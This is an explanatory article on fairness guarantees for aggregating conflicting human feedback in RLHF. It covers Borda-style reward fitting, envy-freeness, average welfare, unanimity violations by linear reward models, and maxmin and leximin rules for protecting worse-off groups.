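# Fairness guarantees for aggregating conflicting human feedback in AI alignment: efficiency and envy-style criteria

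## How conflicting feedback becomes one model, and what fairness could mean there

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn first from a large amount of text and then from people's judgements of their answers. These people often disagree. Sometimes one of them has misread the answer, but on many questions, such as how blunt to be with a frightened patient or what to say about abortion, they disagree because they want different things from the model, and usually everyone still gets the same one.

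A fairness guarantee is a formal condition on how a developer turns the conflicting judgements into the finished model. It rules out some outcomes as unfair to a person or a group, whatever the judgements are. Most of the candidates come from two older fields, social choice theory and fair division. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of voting and other ways to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Fair division is the study in economics and mathematics of how to split goods between people with different tastes.

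A few researchers had already applied voting theory to machine ethics, but the research programme took its present shape after a workshop in Berkeley, California, in December 2023. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) drew on the workshop's discussions for a position paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They argued that AI developers have to decide whom to ask, in what format, and how to combine the answers, and that social choice theorists already have decades of results on these questions.

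### From comparisons to a policy

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a model that can already produce sensible text, called the reference policy. A policy gives every possible response $y$ a probability for each prompt $x$ (the user's message, or the conversation so far). Chatbots sample from these probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

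Annotators look at a prompt with two responses and pick the one they like better. The developer fits a reward model to these choices, a function $r(x,y)$ that gives each response a single number. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$, which depends only on the gap between the two rewards. A gap of zero means an even split, a gap of 0.85 means that 70% prefer $y$, and a gap of 2.2 means 90%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. The fitted model must then score responses that no annotator saw, because the comparisons cover a tiny sample of what a chatbot might say.

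In the last stage the developer trains the policy to earn high rewards without drifting too far from the reference policy. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, write the objective as

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL term measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes. If training reached the exact optimum, the result would be

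$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

The value of $\beta$ in this formula affects how often the trained policy gives the response that a minority of annotators prefer. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and 70% of comparisons favour the first, so that the reward gap is 0.85. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy gives the first response 70% of the time. With $\beta = 5$, it gives that response almost 99% of the time, so the response that 30% of annotators preferred almost disappears, even though the annotators' opinions are the same in both cases.

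### Fitting a reward is a vote

A 70% preference for one response can arise in two ways. Every annotator may find the two responses close and pick the first about seven times in ten, or 70% of annotators may pick the first every time while 30% pick the second every time. The pooled comparisons look the same in both cases, so the reward model learns the same gap of 0.85 between the two responses' rewards.

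If the annotators disagree only because of noise, 0.85 is a decent estimate of something they share. If they are divided, there is nothing shared to estimate, and 0.85 is a compromise between two groups, produced by a loss function that nobody chose for its ability to settle disagreements. RLHF usually assumes that disagreement is noise. Conitzer and colleagues point out that its methods treat people's choices as reflecting a single true reward function, apart from random error. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) distinguish generalising a set of preferences to new outputs from deciding how to aggregate preferences when people differ, two problems that this assumption treats as one. They observed that RLHF researchers had worked almost exclusively on generalising.

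Suppose, as an idealisation, that the developer knows the true preference shares for every pair of responses to a prompt and can give each response whatever reward best fits those shares under the loss function. The fitted rewards then rank the responses exactly by Borda score, which is the probability that a random annotator prefers a response to a randomly drawn rival. In an election with full rankings, this score amounts to the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule in which last place earns no points, the next place up earns one, and so on.

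The proof is short. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each response's reward must be zero, and Halpern and colleagues show that this condition comes to

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry formula and $z$ is a randomly drawn rival. The right-hand side rises whenever $r(y)$ rises. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward, and the reverse. The identity itself is old: it appears in a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

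Real reward models only approximate this, since they see few comparisons and must score all responses with one set of parameters. Still, the result shows that RLHF tends towards Borda scoring, which favours responses that do tolerably well against most rivals and marks down those that split opinion. Some people will like that, and others will find it bland. The result also depends on how developers clean their data. Many replace each split verdict with the majority's choice before fitting, and Halpern and colleagues note that this swaps Borda for Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority contests they win.

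Whether the choice of rule matters depends on the opinions, but it can matter completely. The 2024 position paper by Conitzer and colleagues has an example with 23 voters and three alternatives:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three reasonable voting rules each elect a different alternative. Borda elects C, with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff, which eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places and recounts, elects A. Ranked pairs, which discards the narrowest majority when majorities form a cycle, elects B.

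No rule is best in every respect, so the choice can't be avoided. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more alternatives, only a dictatorship meets three mild-looking demands. The rule must produce a complete and consistent ranking from any set of individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two alternatives based only on how people rank those two. Anyone who aggregates rankings must therefore give up at least one of these demands or accept a dictatorship, and a developer who runs RLHF on divided opinions has made that trade-off without stating it.

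An election is simpler than aggregating annotators' feedback. Dai and Fleisig note that voters rank a fixed slate of candidates, while annotators each see a few samples from an endless space of texts, may not represent the population, and help build a scoring function instead of choosing a winner. Theorems about voting therefore must be adapted before they apply to reward models.

### A small example

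A single example can distinguish most of the proposed guarantees. Suppose people ask a model about a contested moral question. Group A makes up 70% of the population and group B 30%. Response *a* takes A's side, response *b* takes B's side, and response *c* is a compromise that both groups find acceptable but not ideal.

| Response | Worth to group A (70%) | Worth to group B (30%) |
|---|---|---|
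| *a* | 1 | 0 |
| *b* | 0 | 1 |
| *c* | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The numbers are utilities, scaled so that each group's worst response counts 0 and its best counts 1. The policy may mix responses, and if it gives them with probabilities $p_a$, $p_b$ and $p_c$, group A's utility is $p_a + 0.6\,p_c$ and group B's is $p_b + 0.6\,p_c$. *Fair mixing* (2017), a paper on dividing a public decision between several outcomes, interprets such a mixture as either a lottery or shares of time. Both interpretations suit a chatbot that answers the same question thousands of times a day. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that mixing may itself be the fair choice on controversial questions, since any single answer will leave out considerations that matter to one side.

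The example assumes that everyone within a group is identical, that a group values a mixture at its average value, and that the two groups' values are on a common scale. Some of the guarantees below need all of these assumptions, while others need very little of them.

### Efficiency, envy and proportional shares

**Pareto efficiency** is the least controversial demand. A policy is Pareto efficient if no other available policy is at least as good for every group and better for some group. Tossing a coin between *a* and *b* gives each group 0.5, while always answering *c* gives each group 0.6, so the coin toss is inefficient and hard to defend. This assumes that always answering *c* is available. A policy that has to stay close to its reference policy can only use *c* if the reference policy produces *c* at some reasonable rate. But efficiency alone is a weak protection. Always answering *a*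 is also efficient, because any change would make group A worse off.

**Envy-freeness** is the classic stronger requirement. Economists usually credit it to Duncan Foley, who in 1967 proposed calling a distribution equitable if nobody would rather have someone else's share than their own. The idea is older, though. *No Envy* (2021) traces it to a 1930 article in Dutch by Jan Tinbergen, and *Fair Allocation Rules* (Thomson, 2007), a survey of the economics of fairness, reports that Tinbergen had worked it out in conversation with the physicist Paul Ehrenfest.

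Suppose Nora and Sam have six apples and six oranges to divide. Nora values an apple at 3 and an orange at 1, and Sam values them the other way round. If each takes three of both, neither envies the other, because the baskets are identical, and each has fruit worth 12. But this division is inefficient, because both would do better if Nora took all the apples and Sam all the oranges. Each would then have fruit worth 18 and still not envy the other, whose basket would be worth only 6 to them. If Nora instead gets all the apples and half the oranges, her basket is worth 21 to her. Sam's is worth 9 to him, and he envies Nora because hers would be worth 15 to him. This division is still efficient, since no change would make one of them better off without making the other worse off.

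Two features made this test popular. Each person applies it with their own values, so nobody has to decide whether Nora's pleasure in an apple exceeds Sam's in an orange. For divisible goods, the test is also compatible with efficiency under standard assumptions about preferences. Thomson gives the simplest argument for this, which uses a market. Everyone gets the same budget and trades at prices at which supply meets demand. Each person could have afforded anyone else's basket but chose their own.

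A **proportional share** is a cruder entitlement. In its original form, each of $n$ people should get at least $1/n$ of what they would get if they decided everything alone. For goods with additive values, envy-freeness implies proportionality. If Sam values his own basket at least as much as the other one, it must be worth at least half the total to him. Sam's basket was worth 9 out of 24 to him, so he got less than his proportional share.

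When a policy serves millions of people, a $1/n$ share is close to nothing, so the useful version of the guarantee applies to groups. A group that makes up a fraction $w$ of the population should get at least $w$ times the utility of its favourite policy. In the example, A is entitled to 0.7 and B to 0.3. In *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods*, Fain, Munagala and Shah (2018) motivate the move to groups with the example of a city that can fund two projects out of four. A little over half the voters want a school and a library, and the rest want a college and a museum. Funding the two projects with the most votes gives the city a school and a library and leaves nearly half the voters with nothing, although one project from each pair seems the obvious compromise. They argue that if half the population has identical preferences, it should be able to get at least half of its maximum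 utility.

A policy can always honour such shares only if it can mix responses. Fain, Munagala and Shah describe a case with two people and two outcomes, each of value to only one of them. Without mixing, one person gets nothing, so no rule can guarantee both people any positive fraction of their shares. With mixing, a policy can honour every share by giving each group its favourite response with a probability equal to the group's size. In the example with groups A and B, that means answering *a* 70% of the time and *b* 30% of the time, for utilities of 0.7 and 0.3, which are exactly the groups' shares. But this policy is inefficient, because answering *a* 40% of the time and *c* 60% of the time is better for both groups, giving A 0.76 and B 0.36. Efficiency doesn't guarantee the shares either, since always answering *a* is efficient but leaves B with nothing.

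### Why nobody can envy a shared policy

One would expect envy-freeness, the strongest of these ideas when there is fruit to divide, to be the natural guarantee for a minority like B. For a shared model it guarantees nothing at all. Write $\pi_i$ for the policy that person $i$ receives and $u_i$ for that person's utility. Envy-freeness is the condition

$$u_i(\pi_i) \geq u_i(\pi_j) \quad \text{for every pair } i, j$$

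If everyone receives the same policy $\pi$, this condition reduces to $u_i(\pi) \geq u_i(\pi)$, which every policy satisfies. This includes the policy that always answers *a* and a policy that insults every user.

Well before anyone applied envy-freeness to chatbots, researchers studying public decisions had found that it cannot distinguish between outcomes everyone shares. *Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) gives the example of Alice and Bob going out to dinner. Alice loves Italian food and dislikes Indian, and Bob is the reverse. If they go to an Italian restaurant, Bob may well be unhappy, but he does not envy Alice, because trading places with her would leave him eating the same food. Thomson gives a more formal version, using an economy with one private good, such as money, and one public good, such as street lighting. A distribution in this economy is envy-free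 exactly when everyone has the same amount of money, no matter how much lighting the town buys or who wanted it. A single policy shared by everyone is like this economy without the private good, so every such policy is envy-free.

Group B envies group A's satisfaction with the model's answers, or perhaps its luck in having tastes that the model suits. Counting this as a complaint requires comparing A's utility of 1 with B's utility of 0, and the no-envy test was appealing because it avoided such comparisons. The case for protecting the worst-off group does rely on them, but that is a different criterion with its own difficulties. Mixing does not create envy either. Two users who ask the same question may get different answers, and one may prefer the other's, but both had the same chance of each answer beforehand.

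Ebadian, Freeman and Shah observe in *Harm Ratio* that work on public decisions has mostly dropped fairness criteria that let one person object that another's wishes counted for too much. In the example, B has that objection to a policy that always answers *a*, but the no-envy condition cannot capture it.

Envy-style criteria can still be applied in two ways. One is to restate envy as harm, by asking how much better off a person could be if the decision gave no weight to someone else, rather than whether they would prefer that person's share. The harm ratio of Ebadian and colleagues roughly measures this harm. The other is to give people different policies, so that they again have separate allotments to compare, as they do under the envy-free classifiers that computer scientists have designed for other decisions. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group that cannot agree on a restaurant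 and splits up, though they add that a national government may need one system for all its citizens. Halpern and colleagues describe existing methods that train separate reward models for clusters of annotators, or infer an individual user's reward from a handful of choices. They also report the worry that such models will feed people's existing views back to them.

Researchers differ over which guarantee to demand. Some prioritise efficiency and want a policy that never overrides a unanimous preference and, subject to that, maximises average utility across the population. Others want the policy that makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. A third view is that a group's influence on the policy should match its size, so that 30% of the population can neither dictate the outcome nor be ignored. Others doubt that anyone can measure utilities well enough to apply these criteria, and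 look for guarantees that need only people's rankings of the options. Some reject a single shared policy and would let the model behave differently for different groups.

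## The case for efficiency first: unanimity and average welfare

People who put efficiency first require a rule to satisfy unanimity, meaning that it never overrides a preference everyone shares. They also require it to maximize average welfare, which is average utility with each person counted once.

A policy that maximises average welfare also meets the first demand, Pareto efficiency, because any policy that was better for one group and worse for nobody would have a higher average. The rule also looks fairer over many questions than it does on one. In the example with groups A and B, always answering *a* gives an average of 0.7, and always answering *c*, the compromise, gives 0.6. Suppose a model faces thousands of such questions, and each person is in the majority on 70% of them, in no fixed pattern. Siding with the majority every time then gives each person about 0.7, while the compromise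 gives each person 0.6, so always choosing the compromise would make everybody worse off. This argument fails if the same 30% of people lose every time, which is a real possibility for moral and political questions, where a person's views on different issues tend to be correlated.

### What comparisons imply about the average

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a more technical argument for the average. It divides the population into user types, each with its own reward function, and assumes that each type's choices follow a formula such as Bradley–Terry. Since choices then depend only on the gaps between rewards, adding 1 to all of one type's rewards changes none of that type's choices, and we cannot distinguish the two versions however much choice data we collect.

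They then ask which ways of combining the types' rewards rank the responses identically under every version of those rewards that fits the data. Under weak technical assumptions, they prove that only weighted sums (plus a constant) do. The table uses the example to show why. It gives each response's average utility, the utility of its worse-off group, and the simple product of the two groups' utilities, before and after adding 1 to group A's utility for every response.

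| Response | Average | Minimum | Product | Average, A + 1 | Minimum, A + 1 | Product, A + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| *b* | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| *c* | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.96 |

The average ranks the responses in the order *a*, *c*, *b* both times. Under both the minimum and the product, the top response changes from *c* to *b*, even though nobody's behaviour has changed. The theorem does not specify the weights, and Shirali and colleagues use equal ones because unequal weights would need a strong justification. They concede that how to aggregate is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

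How convincing this is depends on how the zero points and units of utility are set. Setting each group's worst response to 0 fixes the zero points by convention and makes the minimum well defined again. That convention needs its own defence, since a group's worst response depends on which responses are on the list. But the average has a similar problem with units. Under the choice formula, more consistent choices imply larger reward gaps, so a group that chooses consistently counts for more in the average than one that wavers, although consistency may be a poor guide to how much is at stake for someone.

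### The information that averaging needs

No method can reliably recover average reward from anonymous comparisons. Suppose 70% of comparisons favour one response over another. Everyone might mildly prefer it, with a reward gap of 0.85, or 80% of people might prefer it with a gap of 1.95 while the other 20% prefer its rival with a gap of 10. The Bradley–Terry formula gives 70% in both cases, but the popular response has the higher average reward only in the first. Shirali and colleagues prove that this problem arises for any continuous choice model with at least two types of people and two responses.

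Even a little information about the annotators helps. Write $\Delta_u$ for the amount by which type $u$'s reward for one response exceeds its reward for the other, and $\bar\Delta$ for the average of these gaps. The share of comparisons that the first response wins is then roughly

$$\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}_u(\Delta_u)$$

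Standard training in effect drops the second term. If the dataset records which pairs of labels came from the same person, a developer can estimate the variance and add back an approximation of the term.

With a label from every user type on every pair, a developer can learn the average exactly, given enough data. Shirali and colleagues use only the pairs on which all types gave the same verdict. The odds of the two possible unanimous verdicts are

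$$\frac{P(\text{all choose } y)}{P(\text{all choose } y')} = \prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}$$

so the frequencies of these verdicts reveal the sum of the gaps, and hence their average. The method throws away every comparison on which the types disagreed. They prove that, with more than three types, every loss function of this kind that trains the policy directly and converges on the right answer has to do the same. In the example, if A and B always choose in line with their own preferences, they disagree on every pair and no data would survive. A developer can avoid the waste by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results, which costs more training and storage.

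Their main experiment used Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, and three types of simulated user, who preferred long, short and mid-length text respectively. Ordinary reward learning agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and the consensus method agreed on 93.9%. For policies trained directly on comparisons, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. To get consensus labels, though, they redrew the simulated users' choices until all three agreed. Real annotators would have to supply many more labels for the same result, so the comparison favors the consensus method.

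### What current methods maximise instead

Ordinary RLHF does not optimise for average welfare. When each response's score can be fitted independently, it produces the Borda ranking instead. Shirali and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, produces the same ranking. In DPO, the ranking is given by how much training raises or lowers each response's probability relative to the reference policy.

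In this idealised setting, reward learning satisfies unanimity. Suppose everyone prefers $y$ to $y'$ and each person's preferences are consistent. Anyone who prefers $y'$ to a third response then also prefers $y$ to that response, so $y$ does at least as well as $y'$ against every other response. Since $y$ also wins every comparison with $y'$, it has a higher Borda score and therefore a higher reward.

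Borda can still miss the response with the highest average value. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third swap the values for long and short, and the rest value a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries both average 1.33, and medium ones average 1. Yet under the Bradley–Terry formula, the medium summary wins about 50.3% of its comparisons against each of the others, so Borda ranks it first.

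Borda scores also depend on which alternatives the annotators see. Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to estimate the rewards that American political groups assign to different answers. For 306 of the questions, changing the mix of alternatives could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the top answer. The estimates rely on an assumed choice model, so the counts are rough. A chatbot's candidate answers often include many paraphrases of the same point, and Halpern and colleagues report that adding near-duplicates can change the rewards of unrelated responses.

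**Nash learning from human feedback** avoids scores altogether. Write $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ for the probability that a random annotator prefers a response from policy $\pi$ to one from policy $\pi'$. Nash learning looks for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

The solution wins at least half the time against any other policy. Developers approach it through self-play, training a policy against opponents made from its earlier versions. For a single prompt with a finite list of responses and no penalty for leaving the reference policy, the solution is the same as an old voting rule called a maximal lottery, which is a mixture of responses with a non-negative expected majority margin against every other mixture. The margin between two responses is the share of people who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the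 second. The two rules coincide because the probability of winning is one half plus half the expected margin.

In the election with 23 voters, for example, where three voting rules chose three different winners, A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majorities form a cycle. The maximal lottery chooses A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11, and C, the Borda winner, with only 1/11. Each alternative has an expected majority margin of zero against that mixture. A maximal lottery never gives any probability to a response if everyone prefers another one on the list. Moving that probability to the preferred response would create a mixture that beats the original, and by definition no mixture beats a maximal lottery.

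The example with groups A and B has no cycle. Response *a* beats both *b* and *c* by 70% to 30%, and the Borda scores are 0.7 for *a*, 0.5 for *c* and 0.3 for *b*. Nash learning puts all its weight on *a*, and so does RLHF once the developer removes the KL penalty. This gives the highest possible average welfare, 0.70, and leaves group B with 0. This policy is also Pareto efficient, so protecting a minority requires some other criterion.

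Majority preference and average welfare agree here partly by luck. If *c* were worth 0.8 to each group instead of 0.6, it would have the higher average, but no ranking would change. Borda and Nash learning would receive the same comparisons and still choose *a*.

The KL penalty makes the result less bad for group B, but no principle determines by how much. If the reference policy gives the three responses equal probability, fitting the rewards and training with $\beta = 1$ leaves B with a utility of about 0.35, compared with about 0.03 for $\beta = 5$. If every mixture is available, the policy trained with $\beta = 1$ is also inefficient, for the same reason that tossing a coin between *a* and *b* is.

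### How a reward model can overrule everyone

The argument for unanimity assumed that each response's score could be set independently, which real reward models don't allow. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest model with this limitation. Each response has a list of numerical features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, $r_\theta(y) = \langle\theta, \phi(y)\rangle$, with the same weights $\theta$ for all responses. This corresponds to training only the final layer of a language model and freezing the rest. They assume that each annotator also ranks responses by some weighted sum of the features, and that the developer sees everyone's complete ranking.

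Even under these generous conditions, the fitted reward can violate unanimity. They prove this for every loss function that is strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing, provided that a reward gap of zero does not minimize the loss. This covers Bradley–Terry fitting and most of its usual alternatives. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out that the published proof uses a wrong parameter value and that correcting it fixes the proof.

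The original proof uses six responses, but Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) observe in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that four are enough. For an example with four responses, suppose the features measure how far a response takes group A's side and how much detail it gives. Everyone likes detail. Group A scores a response by side plus 0.6 times detail, and group B by 0.6 times detail minus side. As before, A makes up 70% of the population.

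| Response | Side | Detail | Worth to A | Worth to B | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 | 1.064 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | 90 | −30 | 0.666 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.001 |

Both groups prefer response 4 to response 3, and they disagree about every other pair. Bradley–Terry fitting still gives response 3 the higher reward.

The fit has only two weights to explain six comparisons. The majority picks the less detailed of responses 1 and 2, but the more detailed response when response 2 is compared with either of the last two. Detail therefore predicts the disputed choices poorly, and the fit gives a point of side about nineteen times the weight of a point of detail. Response 4 has two more points of detail but one less point of side, which lowers its score at those weights. The unanimous comparison could correct the weights, but its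 two responses are so similar that misranking them adds very little to the loss.

Averaging the two groups' own weights gives a linear reward that avoids the violation. The averaged weights are 0.4 for side and 0.6 for detail, which rank response 4 above response 3 and put response 2 first. The violation therefore comes from how the loss fits the weights.

Hollender and Kraiczy compare the mechanism to a budget. When people disagree about a comparison, a large reward gap in either direction is penalized because it contradicts some annotators. Disagreement thus limits the size of the weights. Comparisons that are common, or that involve very different responses, most influence how the fit uses this budget, whether or not people agree on them.

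### Restoring unanimity

Ge and colleagues first considered replacing each split verdict with the majority's choice before fitting. If the majority verdicts form a ranking that some linear reward can produce, the fit returns that ranking. But they prove that any linear rule that uses only majority verdicts can still violate unanimity, because it treats a majority of 51% the same as one of 100%. When no linear reward can satisfy all the majorities, the rule has to reverse one of them, and it may reverse one on which everybody agreed.

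Their repair is a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. The final ranking must respect every unanimous preference. The rule fills the ranking from the top, and for each position it considers the responses that some linear reward could put there and picks the one that wins the most head-to-head majority contests. Each possibility can be checked by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, and the number of programs grows with the square of the number of responses.

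For the four responses above, the repair gives the order 1, 2, 4, 3. This restores unanimity, since response 4 is now above response 3, as everyone wanted. But the order is exactly the ranking of group A, the majority, and response 1, which group B likes least, is still first.

Ge and colleagues present their results as theory and did not try to outperform existing methods. The problem may also matter little in practice, because thousands of annotators will rarely agree completely about anything. Hollender and Kraiczy accept this, but suggest that unanimity is more realistic when a model judges responses against a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as some developers have it do. If each principle counts as a voter, violating unanimity means that a response can earn a higher reward than one that is more helpful and less harmful.

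Making the reward model more flexible does not always prevent this failure. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it persists for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, even with only two features and three voters, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, under suitable limits on their parameters. The proofs use enough responses to force the model to behave like a linear one near a chosen point, then place a unanimous pair there. For polynomials of degree $d$, the construction uses $d(d+1)+2$ responses, so a richer model needs more responses before it fails. These are worst-case results, and it is only a conjecture that they extend to the large transformers used as reward models in practice.

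Changing the data can help where a richer model does not. Hollender and Kraiczy show that linear rewards satisfy unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly and the two responses in every comparison are the same distance apart, provided that at least two voters have different directions. Even coverage without equal distances is not enough. No real dataset is this regular, but a developer can easily equalise the distances by rescaling each feature difference before fitting. In the instance with four responses, rescaling alone fixes the problem, because the small difference between responses 3 and 4 then counts as much as any other and detail gets more weight than side.

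Nasipuri and colleagues instead write the requirements into the optimisation. They allow each response a small adjustment on top of its linear reward, and look for the smallest total adjustment that satisfies every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as cycles permit. A solution always exists, even when annotators' rankings do not fit the linear model. The adjustments do not help with new responses, so a second version also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong or gets right by too small a margin. A developer can then keep the linear part and discard the adjustments.

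Nasipuri and colleagues tested this on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups to deliberate over. Five people ranked four statements on each question. In samples of 500 questions, a linear Bradley–Terry reward reversed 2.24% of unanimous preferences on average, and the linear part of the new method reversed 0.44%. The failure therefore occurs outside constructed examples. However, they counted reversals on the same comparisons they used for fitting, with 768 features for 2,000 statements, so the improvement may be smaller on responses that the reward model has never seen.

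## The case for protecting the worst-off group

Always answering *a* gives an average utility of 0.7. The average would be the same if both groups had a utility of 0.7, so it doesn't show that group B gets nothing. Egalitarians instead judge a policy by how well its worst-off group does.

The best-known argument for a floor comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1971 that people should choose the principles of their society as if they did not know their place in it. He argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible, measured by things like income and opportunity rather than utility. The economist John Harsanyi objected that somebody with an equal chance of being anyone would maximise average utility. In the example, that person would accept a 30% risk of getting 0 for a 70% chance of getting 1.

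Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, brought the egalitarian rule into RLHF. Write $U_u(\pi)$ for the utility that group $u$ gets from policy $\pi$. The **maxmin rule** chooses

$$\max_\pi \min_u U_u(\pi)$$

In the example, the two groups' utilities add up to $p_a + p_b + 1.2\,p_c$. This is at most 1.2, so the worse-off group's utility can't exceed 0.6, and it reaches 0.6 only if the policy always answers *c*. That policy is also efficient, but average welfare falls from 0.7 to 0.6.

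### Leximin, regret and comparing groups

The maxmin rule can leave ties, and some of the tied policies may be inefficient. Suppose there is no compromise *c*, but *a* and *b* each come in a plain and a technical version, and a third group cares only about plain language. Since A and B want opposite things, the worst-off group can get at most 0.5, which requires half of the answers to be on each side. All such policies tie under maxmin if at least half of their answers are plain. The **leximin** rule breaks the tie by comparing the second-worst-off groups, then the third-worst-off, and so on. It selects a policy with only plain answers, which helps the third group without making A or B worse off.

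Leximin is always efficient. If another policy were better for one group and worse for none, its utilities, sorted from lowest to highest, would be at least as high in every position and higher in some, so it would have ranked higher under leximin.

**Minimax regret** protects the group that loses most compared with its own best policy, $\pi_u^*$:

$$\min_\pi \max_u \big[\,U_u(\pi_u^*) - U_u(\pi)\,\big]$$

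The group with the lowest utility need not be the one that would gain most from a different policy. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) similarly points out that when a method minimises the largest training loss of any group, a group with a smaller loss may still be far from the best it could have had.

All these rules require comparisons between groups, but of different kinds. Maxmin and leximin depend on which group is worse off, so the groups' utilities must have a common zero point and a common unit. Regret is the difference between two utilities of the same group, so adding a constant to that group's utilities doesn't change it, and only the unit has to be common. The average also requires only a common unit.

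In the example, each group's best response is worth 1 to that group, so maxmin and minimax regret both choose *c*. They no longer agree if group B's utilities are divided by five. B's utilities could be smaller because B has less at stake or because the method of estimating them compressed them.

| Rule | Original utilities | B's utilities divided by five |
|---|---|---|
| Average welfare | always *a* | always *a* |
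| Maxmin | always *c* | *b* 71%, *c* 29% |
| Minimax regret | always *c* | *a* 62%, *c* 38% |

Under maxmin, B now looks badly off under any policy, so the policy moves far towards *b* and leaves both groups with about 0.18. Minimax regret instead moves the policy towards *a*, because B can never lose more than 0.2.

### What a single reward does to a small group

Chakraborty and colleagues begin with an impossibility result for RLHF with one reward model. Suppose group $u$ makes up a fraction $\eta_u$ of the annotators and prefers one response to another with probability $p_u$. The reward model learns the pooled probability $p = \sum_u \eta_u p_u$. If group A is 70% of the annotators and everybody in it prefers *a* to *b*, while everybody in group B, the other 30%, prefers *b*, the pooled probability of preferring *a* is 0.7. This is 0.3 away from A's own probability and 0.7 away from B's.

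With more than two groups, the proof measures how far apart two groups are by the total variation distance between their choice probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. The triangle inequality then gives

$$d(p_u, p) \;\geq\; (1-\eta_u)\,\epsilon_u, \qquad \epsilon_u = d(p_u,p_j) - \max_{k\neq u} d(p_k,p_j)$$

for any other group $j$. The bound is useful only if $\epsilon_u$ is positive, which means that $u$ is further from $j$ than every other group is.

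The next step assumes that rewards are weighted sums of bounded features. Choice probabilities can then change only so fast as the weights change, so a large gap in probabilities implies a gap between the pooled weights and the group's own. Finally, the KL penalty makes the training objective curved around its optimum, so a policy trained on the wrong weights must score measurably worse. The result is a lower bound on what group $u$ loses under RLHF compared with a policy trained for that group alone:

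$$\text{loss}_u \;\geq\; C\,\epsilon_u^2\,(1-\eta_u)^2$$

The constant $C$ depends on the features, the policy and the strength of the KL penalty. The published theorem omits the two squares that its lemma requires, so the guaranteed loss is smaller than the theorem states.

The bound grows as a group becomes smaller or more unusual. This does not favor maxmin in particular, because no shared policy can be best for two groups that want different things. For example, always answering *c* leaves both A and B 0.4 short of their best. Under the theorem, however, a single reward tends to put more of the shortfall on small and distinctive groups. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists MaxMin-RLHF among the methods that make the aggregation rule more explicit, but says some of this work is not yet settled practice.

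The experimental evidence of the problem is weak. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters who made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. One group preferred concise answers, another detailed ones, and a third technical ones. A single reward model predicted the choices of the best-served group 56.2% of the time and those of the worst-served group 40.3% of the time. Clustering the raters and fitting a separate model to each of three clusters raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and reduced the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

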